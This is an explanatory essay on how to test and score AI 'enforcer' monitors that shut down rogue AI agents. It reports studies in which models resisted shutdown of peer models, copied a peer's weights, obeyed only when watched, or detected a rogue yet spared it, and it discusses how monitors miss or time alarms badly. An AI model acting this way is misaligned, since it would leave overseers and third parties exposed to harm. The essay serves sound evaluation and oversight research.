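The models may have been responding to the way the researchers wrote the scenarios. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research in which models' resistance to their *own* shutdown nearly disappeared when prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. That answers the specific point, but the prompts did tell models that they needed no permission to complete the task. The system prompt also encouraged them to read a memory file that was entirely about the peer, which strongly hints that the relationship matters. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also found that resistance depended on the wording of the instruction and its position in the prompt,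 so any single rate applies only to a model with a particular prompt.

Potter and colleagues themselves raise another possibility, that the models were role-playing. OpenBrain is also the name of the AI company in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which an AI turns against its makers, so some models may have continued a familiar story. The researchers also ran the weight-copying tasks in software that companies use, and Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently. Even there, agents in 16 runs found a sign that the test was staged, because the "weights" were almost entirely zeros, but the researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result.

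Ordinary caution could explain some of the copying. In one task, the model had instructions to move essential files before a server closed, but also to move only files updated in 2025 or later. The peer's weights dated from 2024. A careful employee might save a huge, irreplaceable file in that situation without caring about the AI. Caution alone doesn't easily explain why models did more for trusted peers, but they may have taken a high trust score as a sign that the peer was valuable to the company.

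The follow-up includes several controls that could separate these explanations:

| What the researchers changed | What a comparison could show |
|---|---|
| Gave the peer the name of another model family, or an invented name | Whether models favour their own family |
| Replaced the weights with a customer database and stated that the company no longer needed it | Whether models protect any valuable file |
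| Told the model explicitly to grade strictly, leave the settings alone or not move files | Whether it had misunderstood the task |
| Used the name of the model's real developer | Whether the fictional company prompted role-play |
| Removed the encouragement to work independently | Whether that wording caused the resistance |

The database is the most useful of these for telling solidarity from caution. A model that rescues the weights and the database equally often is reluctant to delete things in general, while one that rescues only the weights is responding to something about the AI.

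*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on the forum LessWrong, repeated parts of the experiment on five of the models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size sometimes differed. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash on an unchanged set-up, perhaps because Google had altered the model. A score for an enforcer built on a hosted model could go out of date in the same way.

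The replicators then swapped the AI peer for a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected people and AIs. This counts against a special loyalty among AIs, but not conclusively. If each comparison had about 50 runs per side, like the rest of the replication, chance alone could produce or hide a gap of nearly 20 percentage points. A general reluctance to harm colleagues would still be a problem in an enforcer, since it too would leave the rogue running.

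Two of their other findings affect how to score a test. In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. This resembles detecting a rogue and sparing it. The replicators also tested a small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training. The combined rate of the four kinds of resistance barely changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but weight copying fell from 9.1 to 2.8 while obeying only when watched rose from 0.7 to 5.0. Testers who looked only for copying would have thought that training had mostly fixed the problem.

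### Do models go easy on their own work?

An enforcer that isn't trying to protect a rogue might still spare it because it underestimates the harm. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions, such as changes to a program. The models rated the same actions both in the conversation where they had just taken them and in a new conversation.

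Models were often more lenient in the first situation. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code containing a security flaw that a hidden instruction had led them to write. In another, the chance that a model rated working code above faulty code fell from 99% to about 90%. Simply telling a model that it had written the code changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10 in most cases, and the effect was much weaker when another model had written it.

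An enforcer that reads an unfamiliar agent's logs in a fresh conversation should mostly avoid this bias, but one that started or approved the suspect earlier in the same conversation might not. Khullar and colleagues warn that tests with fixed examples can hide the bias, so planted logs written by someone else could make such an enforcer look better than it is.

Researchers have also tested whether models favour other members of their family when they grade answers. This is hard to measure because a family's answers may deserve high marks. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four model families judge one another's answers. Every judge tended to rate Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly, so a naive comparison made the Qwen judge look very biased, with 16 percentage points more support for Qwen than for the others, and the Yi judge look fair.

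The test for family bias kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. A family's bias is the average support its answers get from its own judge minus the average they get from the other judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Much of it seems related to familiarity, since judges could predict text from their own family more easily.

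Other results are mixed:

- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranking eight medical answers put their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than other judges did.
- Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found family bias in Claude and GPT judges but not in Llama or Mistral.
- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama slightly favoured their own families, while Qwen was harsher on its own by 2.8 points.
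- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no effect in any of three families.

Labels alone may have little effect on newer models. Anthropic tested whether Claude models rated a transcript higher when told that Claude had written it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism but that ratings from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 changed by less than 0.2 points out of 10. In *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents didn't rate code higher when it was labelled as the work of their own company's model.

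A bias of a few points could change the verdict in a close case, but rarely in the case of a blatant rogue. None of these judges had to shut anything down, so their results show how a model's assessment might be biased, but not whether the model would act against another AI.

### A test with four kinds of rogue

To find out whether an enforcer spares its relatives, testers could plant rogues built on the enforcer's own model, on a sister model from the same developer and on an unrelated model. They would add an ordinary program, with no AI in it, that does the same harm. Here are invented results for 100 plants of each kind:

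| Planted rogue | Detected | Stopped | Catch rate | Share of detected rogues stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer's own model | 80 | 48 | 48% | 60% |
| Sister model | 80 | 56 | 56% | 70% |
| Unrelated model | 60 | 54 | 54% | 90% |
| Ordinary program | 90 | 81 | 81% | 90% |

The enforcer caught sister rogues and unrelated rogues at nearly the same rate, but for different reasons. It detected the unrelated rogues less often but stopped nearly all of those it detected, while it let 30% of the detected sister rogues go. If it had stopped all three kinds of AI less often than the ordinary program, that would suggest a reluctance to act against AIs in general. Low figures in every row would suggest caution, or instructions that never made clear when it may act.

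Even the pattern in the table doesn't prove favouritism, because rogues built on the enforcer's model might be better at persuading enforcers not to act, or might do less obvious damage. Testers can check by using the method of Awuni and colleagues to run the same rogues past an enforcer built on the unrelated model. If that enforcer also stops only 60% of the rogues it detects, the leniency has more to do with how the rogues behave than with which model the enforcer shares. If it stops 90%, favouritism becomes a much more likely explanation. Testers could also replay identical actions with only the model's name changed in the logs. This would isolate the effect of the name but miss any effect of a familiar writing style, so they would need live rogues as well.

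Detection is hard to record because an enforcer that wants to spare a rogue may not admit noticing it. The marks in the peer-preservation study suggest a way around this. Testers could show the same case to a second copy of the enforcer that has no power to act, and tell it that nothing will happen to the suspect. Suppose this copy calls 85% of the planted AI rogues unauthorised, but the working enforcer flags only 60%. The working enforcer may be hiding what it found, or it may reasonably require stronger evidence before a shutdown. If it requires stronger evidence, the gap should be about as large for ordinary programs that are equally hard to judge, and it should also flag fewer innocent lookalikes than the copy does. A gap could also appear if the enforcer suspects a test.

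Comparing only detected cases can also mislead testers. If the enforcer detects its sister model's rogue agents only when they are blatant, it may stop nearly all of those and appear impartial. Testers can reduce this problem by using matched scenarios and comparing only those in which the enforcer detected every version.

Additional planted cases would help explain any reluctance to stop a rogue agent. One could be an employee's account doing the same damage, to show whether the enforcer spares people too. Testers could also vary whether stopping the rogue means suspending or deleting it. An enforcer that readily suspends a rogue but won't delete it may only be avoiding an irreversible step, which a provider could accept by leaving deletion to people. If the enforcer keeps a memory of past work, some of the rogues should be agents it has cooperated with, given how much trust affected the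 models' behavior in the experiment.

For every rogue that the enforcer detects but doesn't stop, testers should note whether the enforcer referred the case to a person, refused openly, did nothing or helped the rogue. The enforcer's instructions may require a referral. Testers would need about 200 detected rogues of each kind, or more if they reuse scenarios, to have an 80% chance of telling a true action rate of 80% from one of 90%. Detecting a bias as small as those among the judges would take even more.

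## How should wrongful actions be scored alongside catches?

Testers who know an enforcer's catch rate and wrongful action rate still need a way to weigh the innocent systems it stops against the rogues it catches. The right weighting depends on how rare rogues are and how much harm each kind of error does, and testers can't learn either from the test itself.

### Two enforcers on the same test

Suppose testers plant 100 rogues and 1,000 innocents and run two enforcers on all of them. Enforcer A stops 98 rogues and wrongly stops 40 innocents. Enforcer B stops 90 rogues and wrongly stops 2 innocents. Let *M* be the penalty for a miss and *W* the penalty for a wrongful stop, and suppose for now that *M* is 10 and *W* is 1.

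| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (*c*) | Rogues stopped ÷ all rogues | 98% | 90% |
| Wrongful action rate (*w*) | Innocents stopped ÷ all innocents | 4% | 0.2% |
| Precision | Rogues stopped ÷ all agents stopped | 71% | 98% |
| Total cost | Misses × *M* + wrongful stops × *W* | 60 | 102 |

A wins on cost. Its eight extra catches save 80, and its 38 extra wrongful stops cost only 38.

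### Reweighting to the real base rate

One case in eleven was rogue in this test. Testers have good reason to plant so many, because they would learn almost nothing about the catch rate from a test with one rogue among 10,000 innocents. But real rogues are presumably much rarer than one in eleven.

Suppose the cloud provider runs a million agents and 100 of them are rogue. If the enforcers keep the rates they had in the test, A misses 2 rogues and wrongly stops 4% of the 999,900 innocent agents, for a total penalty of about 40,000. B misses 10 rogues and wrongly stops about 2,000 innocent agents, for a total penalty of about 2,100. B now has a much lower penalty than A, although neither enforcer has changed.

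This calculation reweights the test by counting each planted case as many times as there are real cases like it. Each planted rogue represents one real rogue, but each planted innocent represents about 1,000 real ones. (B's 2,000 wrongful stops therefore come from only two cases in the test, and chance could easily have made it one or four.) If *b* is the base rate, the general formulas are:

- expected cost per agent = *b* × (1 − *c*) × *M* + (1 − *b*) × *w* × *W*
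- precision = *b* × *c* ÷ (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *w*)

A is better than B only if its extra catches do more good than its extra wrongful stops do harm. A's catch rate is 8 percentage points higher than B's, and its wrongful action rate is 3.8 points higher. If there are as many innocent agents as rogues, A is better when a miss does more than 0.475 times (3.8 ÷ 8) as much harm as a wrongful stop. This threshold rises in proportion to the number of innocent agents per rogue.

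| Base rate | A's precision | B's precision | A is better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 (the test) | 71% | 98% | 4.75 wrongful stops |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 82% | 47 wrongful stops |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 31% | 475 wrongful stops |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.24% | 4.3% | 4,750 wrongful stops |

The provider doesn't know its base rate, so a table like this is more useful to it than any single row.

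Scoring rules that ignore the base rate can hide an extreme judgement about how much worse a miss is than a wrongful stop. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) describe a monitor that can block an AI agent's action and terminate the agent. They tuned it to maximise the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, with a small deduction for computing costs. At a base rate of one rogue in 10,000 agents, this rule weights a miss 9,999 times as heavily as a wrongful stop, because there are 9,999 innocent agents for every rogue. It would score A above B at any base rate.

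In a test with 81 harmful runs and 68 safe ones, the monitor caught 72.8% of the harmful runs and flagged 5.9% of the safe ones. The researchers note that reducing false alarms would be especially valuable where most runs are harmless. If every flagged agent were terminated, a 5.9% false alarm rate would mean about 59,000 wrongful terminations per million harmless agents.

### Who should set the costs?

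With a penalty of 10 for a miss and 1 for a wrongful stop, the provider with a million agents should switch both enforcers off. All 100 rogues would then run, for a total penalty of 1,000, which is less than half of B's. B is better than running neither enforcer only if a miss counts for more than about 22 wrongful stops, and A only if it counts for more than about 408. B remains the best of the three options up to 4,750, and A is the best above that.

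The penalties for a miss (*M*) and a wrongful stop (*W*) also determine how sure an enforcer should be before it acts. If an agent has probability *p* of being rogue, the expected penalty is (1 − *p*) × *W* for stopping it and *p* × *M* for leaving it alone. The enforcer should therefore stop the agent when *p* exceeds *W* ÷ (*M* + *W*). With penalties of 10 for a miss and 1 for a wrongful stop, that threshold is about 9%. Customers might be appalled to learn that the provider would shut them down on a 9% suspicion. If a miss were penalized 1,000 times as heavily as a wrongful stop, the threshold would be only about 0.1%.

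A ratio of 10 is probably far too low for a rogue that copies itself and attacks other companies, and it may be too high for one that only wastes computing time. The people who run the test are badly placed to choose the ratio alone. The provider has to deal with angry customers, but if a rogue escapes, most of the damage may fall on strangers. A company that sells enforcers would be tempted to choose whichever ratio made its own product win.

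It would be fairer to ask customers how much a wrongful shutdown harms them, and to ask a regulator or another body that represents outsiders how much harm a miss does. They should agree on the figures before anyone sees the results. Testers can also publish the raw counts and the break-even ratio, so that people who disagree about the figures can do their own calculation. It is much easier to decide whether a miss is worse than 4,750 wrongful stops than to put an exact figure on the harm it does.

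### Severity and reversibility

So far every wrongful stop has carried the same penalty, which is unrealistic. Suppose A only pauses an agent for a few minutes while a person checks it, and B deletes the agent and its data. If the penalty is 0.1 for a pause and 50 for a deletion, A's total among the million agents falls to about 4,000 and B's rises to about 100,000, so A again has the better score. But a pause does little harm only if somebody is available to end it. At ten minutes each, checking A's 40,000 pauses would take more than 6,600 hours.

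A correct catch can also harm bystanders. If an enforcer cuts off a whole building to stop one rogue, testers should count one catch and also a wrongful action against every other customer in the building. Otherwise they would reward the enforcer for using far more force than it needed.

Antivirus testers have scored false alarms for decades. Virus Bulletin's VB100 certificate long required a product to detect every virus on a standard list and raise no false alarms on a collection of clean files. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing organisation, lowers a product's award if it raises too many false alarms, and estimates how many people use each wrongly flagged file. The estimate matters because a single false alarm, which adds only one to a simple count, can do great damage. In April 2010 an update from McAfee mistook a core Windows file for a virus, and computers around the world crashed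 or kept restarting.

The VB100 rule sets a limit on false alarms, so nobody has to agree on how much a false alarm should count against a catch. Testers of enforcers could likewise reject any enforcer above a certain wrongful action rate and rank the rest by catch rate. If the provider could tolerate 100 wrongful stops among its million agents, the limit would be about 0.01%. A and B would both exceed that limit, and a test with 1,000 innocent agents would be too small to show that any enforcer met it.

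### Catching a rogue at the right moment

An enforcer can also act too late, or before there is anything to stop. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured the timing of monitors that watch coding agents. They collected 127 patterns of misbehaviour, such as sending passwords to an outside server or secretly mining cryptocurrency. Some came from AI agents they had supervised at work, others from security databases and published incidents. AI models then used these patterns to write 9,429 transcripts of 3 to 20 steps each.

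Each rogue transcript has a clean partner, in which the agent does the same task faithfully. The researchers marked the exact step at which each rogue first broke the rules. The main test used 108 rogue transcripts and their 108 clean partners, based on patterns not used to develop the monitors. Each monitor read one step at a time, and only its first alarm counted.

The *early intervention rate* is the share of detected rogues where the alarm came at the first rogue step or up to three steps later. An earlier alarm doesn't count, because the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong. Multiplying this rate by the catch rate gives the share of all rogues that the monitor flagged in time.

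| Monitor | Rogues flagged at any time | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | All rogues flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text-matching rules | 86% | 78% | 0.23 | 20% |
| 23 limits on behaviour | 24% | 25% | 0.08 | 2% |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Rules first, language model for unclear steps | 76% | 44% | 0.40 | 30% |

The 86% catch rate overstates how well the 847 rules performed. Their early intervention rate was 0.23, no better than the 0.24 that a monitor would get by flagging every run at a random step. More than three quarters of their alarms came before any violation, and the average alarm was five steps too early. The rules also flagged 78% of the clean runs, because they match suspicious text that appears in honest work too. An enforcer that acted on these alarms would have shut down most of the rogue agents before they had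 committed a violation.

Testers should count a stop before the first violation as a wrongful action, or at least report it separately from catches. The agents in those early shutdowns would have broken the rules a few steps later, but the enforcer had no way to predict that, and it would have shut down many of the clean partners for the same reasons.

The early intervention rate leaves out misses. OpenAI's o4-mini, used as the monitor, scored 0.97 and flagged only 0.9% of clean runs, but it missed 12% of the rogues. Allowing three steps may also be too generous. If an agent's first rogue step deletes a database, an alarm one step later comes too late to prevent the damage.

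These monitors read fictional transcripts, so any conclusion about when an enforcer would act against live agents is an inference. The rules would probably do no better with live agents, because real logs contain even more innocent text that looks suspicious.

### Which innocents to plant

Felicia and colleagues also tested the monitors on a larger set of 639 rogue transcripts and 639 clean ones, and the monitors' ranking on false alarms reversed. The text-matching rules flagged 18.6% of the clean runs, down from 77.8% on the smaller set, while the language model flagged 36.4%, up from 5.6%. The researchers explain that the clean runs in the larger set came from the same templates they had used to develop the rules, which made them unusually easy for the rules and unusually hard for the language model. They consider the smaller set more reliable, and it probably is.

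The choice of innocents also affects precision. The researchers calculate that about 60% of the language model's alarms would be correct if 8.1% of runs were rogue, a base rate they call realistic. At the same base rate, the catch rate and false alarm rate from the larger set would give about 13%. The rates behind the 60% figure would give about 0.2% if only one run in 10,000 were rogue.

If none of the innocent agents in a test look like rogues, A and B might both have a wrongful action rate of zero. But a test with many lookalikes exaggerates the number of wrongful stops unless testers also reweight the different kinds of innocent agents.

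Suppose 200 of the 1,000 planted innocents were lookalikes and both enforcers made all their wrongful stops among them. A then stops 20% of lookalikes and B stops 1%. If only 1% of the provider's innocent agents are lookalikes, or about 10,000, A wrongly stops about 2,000 customers instead of 40,000, and B stops about 100 instead of 2,000. A becomes the better choice if a miss costs more than about 240 wrongful stops, not 4,750. (This assumes that neither enforcer ever stops an ordinary program, which 800 examples can't establish.)

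Some lookalikes are easy to overlook, such as a security company whose legitimate work triggers an auditor's safety filters. Zhang and colleagues counted a detection whenever these filters caused their auditor model to refuse to examine a transcript. This worked well in their test because most of the refused transcripts were malicious, but in a data centre the same policy could shut the company down.

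Misleading alerts can also change which defender is best. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) compared automated defenders of a simulated computer network by the total cost of attacks and defensive actions. A simple rule did best when every alert was correct, but one of the trained defenders had the lowest cost when there were false and missed alerts, as there would be in practice. A test with unrealistically clean logs may therefore favour an enforcer that acts on every alert.

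### Charging defenders in the CAGE challenges

The CAGE challenges are public competitions in which automated defenders protect a simulated network from a scripted attacker. A defender can "restore" a machine, which removes the attacker but takes the machine out of use for a while. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists the penalties in the second challenge. A defender loses 0.1 points per turn for a breached user machine, 1 for a breached server and 10 when the attacker disrupts the most important server. It also loses 1 point for each restoration, whether or not the machine was breached. The largest penalty therefore equals that of ten restorations, the same ratio as in the example of A and B.

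The simulated users also cause false alerts, as *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains, so a defender that restored every machine with an alert would lose many points. One evaluation in the series included an attacker that never did anything, which is a useful but easy innocent case. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the winning defender always got a perfect score of 0 against it.

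The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, penalizes defenders more directly for harm to users. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), a defender loses points when ordinary users can't work, including when its own blocking or restoring caused the problem. This is a better model for scoring enforcers than a fixed penalty per action, because the points lost depend on how much disruption the action caused.

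In practice, CAGE 4 also has a flat penalty. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) shows that the simulator deducts a point for every restoration a defender orders, although the challenge's published reward tables don't mention this. The penalty made up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two defenders that researchers usually use for comparison. The other, H-MARL, scored about 51 points better, and about 40 of those points came from ordering fewer restorations. A reader who didn't know about the penalty could easily think that H-MARL was much better at keeping attackers out.

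The simulator also deducts a point when a defender orders a restoration while still busy with an earlier action, even though it ignores the order. Rice and colleagues added a rule to KEEP that had access to which machines were really compromised and ordered restorations only for those. This version scored 333 points worse than KEEP alone when it kept repeating its orders, and about the same as KEEP when it waited until the defender was free. The repeating and waiting versions carried out the same actions in all 100 trials, so the whole difference between their scores came from the ignored orders.

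Testers should base an enforcer's main score on what happened to the agents and customers. If a safeguard stops the enforcer from shutting down an innocent customer, testers should still record the attempt because it shows poor judgement, but they shouldn't penalize the enforcer for a shutdown that never happened.

Only 45.6% of KEEP's restorations were of machines that the attacker controlled. This is more than twice the rate expected from choosing at random, but about 42 restorations per trial still hit healthy machines. 71.6% of the restorations were justified if the test is whether an alert had named the machine since its last cleaning. Both measures are useful for scoring an enforcer because they point to different remedies. Shutting down an innocent customer whose logs looked damning is still wrongful, but the remedy is probably better logs, while an enforcer that acts without evidence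 needs better judgement.

### Points for accuracy in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' automated systems had about 143 hours to find and repair security flaws in widely used software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the results in *SoK*, with access to the competition's database. The organisers had planted most of the 63 known flaws. They also sent out 13 flaw reports, 5 of them wrong, to test whether the systems could identify the wrong ones.

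A system could earn up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed, 6 for repairing it and 1 for correctly judging a report. These awards fell over time to half their full value. Systems could also bundle their findings about the same flaw. Each bundle could gain or lose up to 7 points, because a wrong grouping wastes a lot of a developer's time.

Inaccurate systems lost part of their score on each challenge. The penalty was negligible for a system that was right 90% of the time, 6% for one that was right half the time and 13% for one that was right 40% of the time. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. The penalty moved Theori from second place to third. Theori had about 227 points before penalties and Trail of Bits about 220, but Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a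 few challenges.

A penalty of this kind has the same base-rate problem as the total cost. Suppose A and B earn a point for each rogue they stop, and *r* is their precision. On the test, A keeps more than 99% of its points and beats B by 97 to 90. Among the million agents, where nearly all of A's stops are wrongful, A keeps about 1 point and B about 15. Testers would therefore need to reweight before applying the multiplier.

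### Do penalties make enforcers timid?

The main objection to penalizing wrongful actions is that enforcers will learn to do nothing, and there is some evidence for this. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, automated systems had to defend software without interrupting it too much. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that one competitor ran a simulation and concluded that an entry that did nothing would have come third.

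Some teams in the AI Cyber Challenge also lost points by being too cautious. Zhang and colleagues found that three of the systems mainly accepted a report only if they could match it to a flaw they had already proved, and never declared a report false. These systems therefore could not correctly reject any of the five bad reports, and one of them, from Trail of Bits, judged only one report out of 13. Two systems that were willing to judge every report got 9 and 10 right. Teams may have overestimated the penalty for mistakes. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, warns that any false submission significantly lowers the overall score. However, a system that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its score.

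Penalties don't always favour inaction, however. In CAGE 4, a defender that does nothing scores about −6,600, while KEEP scores about −190, because the attacker's damage loses far more points than the restorations do. The Cyber Grand Challenge result suggests that its penalties were badly balanced, not that penalties in general are a mistake. Testers can check the balance by scoring one enforcer that never acts and another that stops everything. If either beats serious competitors, the penalties are probably wrong or the competitors are not yet good enough to use.

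A penalty can make an enforcer timid only if its developers use the score to train it or to choose between versions of it. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared defenders trained with the standard CAGE 2 penalties to defenders trained with a much simpler reward, a point for each turn on which no machine was compromised and the attacker was confined to the least important part of the network. The defenders trained without a penalty for restoring machines restored fewer of them, the opposite of what we would expect if penalties caused timidity. On average, they also had slightly fewer compromised machines (1.29 against 1.41).

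This doesn't mean that developers should drop the penalties, because defenders trained with the simpler reward let the attacker disrupt the most important server 0.28 times per trial, compared with 0.03 times for those trained with the standard penalties. In the worst 5% of trials, they also had more compromised machines, about 3.1 against 2.0. The standard penalties weighted that server ten times as heavily as a restoration. The experiment changed several penalties at once, so it can't isolate the effect of penalizing restorations.

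Enforcers are also more likely to be timid if they can only shut an agent down or ignore it. Testers could let an enforcer refer a case to a person, with a smaller penalty than for a wrongful stop. Suppose B refers every agent it would have stopped, each referral carries a penalty of 0.1, and the reviewer always decides correctly before the rogue does any damage. Across the million agents, B's total penalty falls from about 2,100 to about 310, well below the 1,000 for doing nothing. Referrals need some penalty because otherwise the safest strategy would be to refer all million agents. The penalty should also rise with any damage a rogue does while the case is waiting.

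## What does a score on planted cases say about real rogues?

The comparison of enforcers A and B assumed that their test results were exact and that both would keep the same rates among the provider's million agents. Neither assumption is safe. Luck affects any score, though planting more cases reduces its effect. Planted rogues may also differ from real ones, and planting more of the same kind doesn't fix that.

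### How much could be luck?

Suppose testers plant 60 rogues and an enforcer catches 57 of them, or 95%. Its true catch rate is the share it would catch of an unlimited number of similar planted rogues. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. For 57 out of 60, the interval runs from about 86% to 98%, so the enforcer may miss anywhere from about one in 50 similar rogues to about one in seven.

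Even if an enforcer takes no wrongful action against 300 innocents, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because an enforcer with that rate would get through 300 innocents without a mistake about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would wrongly stop about 10,000 agents in a million. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*, so a provider that could tolerate only 100 wrongful stops per million agents would need a test with about 30,000 innocents and no errors. Enforcer B wrongly stopped 2 of 1,000 innocents, which is compatible with anything from about 550 to 7,300 wrongful stops per million.

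Comparing two enforcers takes more plants than most people would guess. The number that each enforcer needs is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their true catch rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing one that does. For catch rates of 95% and 90%, the answer is about 430 plants each. Testers can save some effort by running the same plants past both enforcers. They might then need only about 160, if the better enforcer misses nothing that the worse one catches. If the two enforcers' misses are unrelated, sharing the plants saves nothing.

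These calculations are also valid only if the testers don't reuse scenarios. Suppose the 60 plants are 12 scenarios run five times each, and the enforcer catches the rogue in every run of 11 scenarios and in no run of the twelfth. Its score is 55 out of 60, with an apparent interval of 82% to 96%. But the real result is 11 out of 12, with an interval of about 65% to 99%.

People also repeat their mistakes, though less completely. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. When a display had two kinds of target, they missed the same kind both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with 6.8% if their misses had been random. Copies of one AI model could be much more consistent in what they miss.

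Airport testers have adopted some of these precautions. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reviewed the TSA's covert tests in 2019. It found that the TSA's inspection office had recruited statisticians, picked airports at random and begun to require a confidence interval for every detection rate. The office ran one scenario, with bombs in carry-on bags, 280 times. It also writes its rules for excluding results before testing begins, so nobody can discard awkward results afterwards.

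### The best of twenty

A developer may build 20 variants of an enforcer, perhaps with different instructions, test them all and choose the one with the highest score. Suppose every variant truly catches 90% of rogues. On 60 plants, each should catch about 54, but some will catch more by chance. The top score will most likely be 58 out of 60, or about 97%, and it will be at least that high about two times in three. The developer would announce a 97% catch rate for an enforcer that catches 90%, and would believe it was better than the other 19.

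The usual confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it is valid only if the enforcer was chosen before anyone saw the scores. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on plants that weren't used to choose it. In this example, it would catch about 54 of 60 new plants. The developer can use the first score to pick a variant, but should publish only the second.

The same thing happens more gradually when a developer repeatedly adjusts one enforcer to improve its score on the same plants. Each adjustment is a small selection for a higher score, so some of the improvement will be luck or will apply only to those plants. A fresh set of plants solves the problem, but only once. If the developer makes further changes after seeing the result, that set has become part of development and somebody has to build another.

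### Rogues that nobody thought to plant

With 6,000 plants instead of 60, a score of 95% would have an interval of about 94.4% to 95.5%, which would measure the enforcer's catch rate for planted rogues very precisely. But suppose a fifth of real rogues are of a kind the testers never imagined. The enforcer might catch none of those or all of them, so even if it catches exactly 95% of the familiar kinds, its catch rate for real rogues could be anywhere from 76% to 96%. The additional 5,940 plants hardly narrow that range.

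One TSA office chose its test scenarios for airport screeners mainly by professional judgement about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. GAO compared the 2017 scenarios with the agency's assessment of likely attacks. The assessment listed 20 attacks through the faster lanes for pre-approved travellers, but only one of the office's 30 test scenarios used such a lane. The weapons in the tests didn't match the assessed threats either. Testers of an AI enforcer could easily create the same mismatch between tests and likely threats if they wrote scenarios about the mistakes they already knew it made.

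How testers carry out a scenario also affects the score. In 2015 a contractor repeated covert tests that local airport staff had been running, and screeners did worse on the contractor's versions. The TSA concluded that its earlier scores had probably been too high, partly because local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret.

Even a difference in session length can matter. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that two of seven AI monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and that their short-session scores did not predict the drop. Testers who plant only rogues that finish within an hour could miss such a weakness.

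Real rogues may also adapt, unlike the software faults in Mills's estimate. A rogue that learns which behaviour leads to a shutdown can stop behaving that way. An enforcer that scores well on this year's planted cases might even help make next year's rogues less like them.

### People miss more when targets are rare

Testers usually plant far more rogues than an enforcer would meet in real use. For human searchers, that difference alone would change the result. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experts also miss more when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in their clinical work but only 12%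 of the same cancers in a session that included many cancers.

Real threats can be much rarer than one in a hundred. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

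A searcher who misses more targets may have lost *sensitivity*, the ability to tell targets from other things, or may have raised their *criterion*, the strength of evidence they need before reporting one. Suppose the searcher judges how suspicious each case looks on a numerical scale. Innocent cases average 0 and rogues average 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, which is 3. If the searcher reports everything above 1.5, they miss 7% of rogues and wrongly flag 7% of innocents. If they raise the criterion to 2.5, they miss 31% of rogues and wrongly flag only 0.6% of innocents, although their sensitivity hasn't changed.

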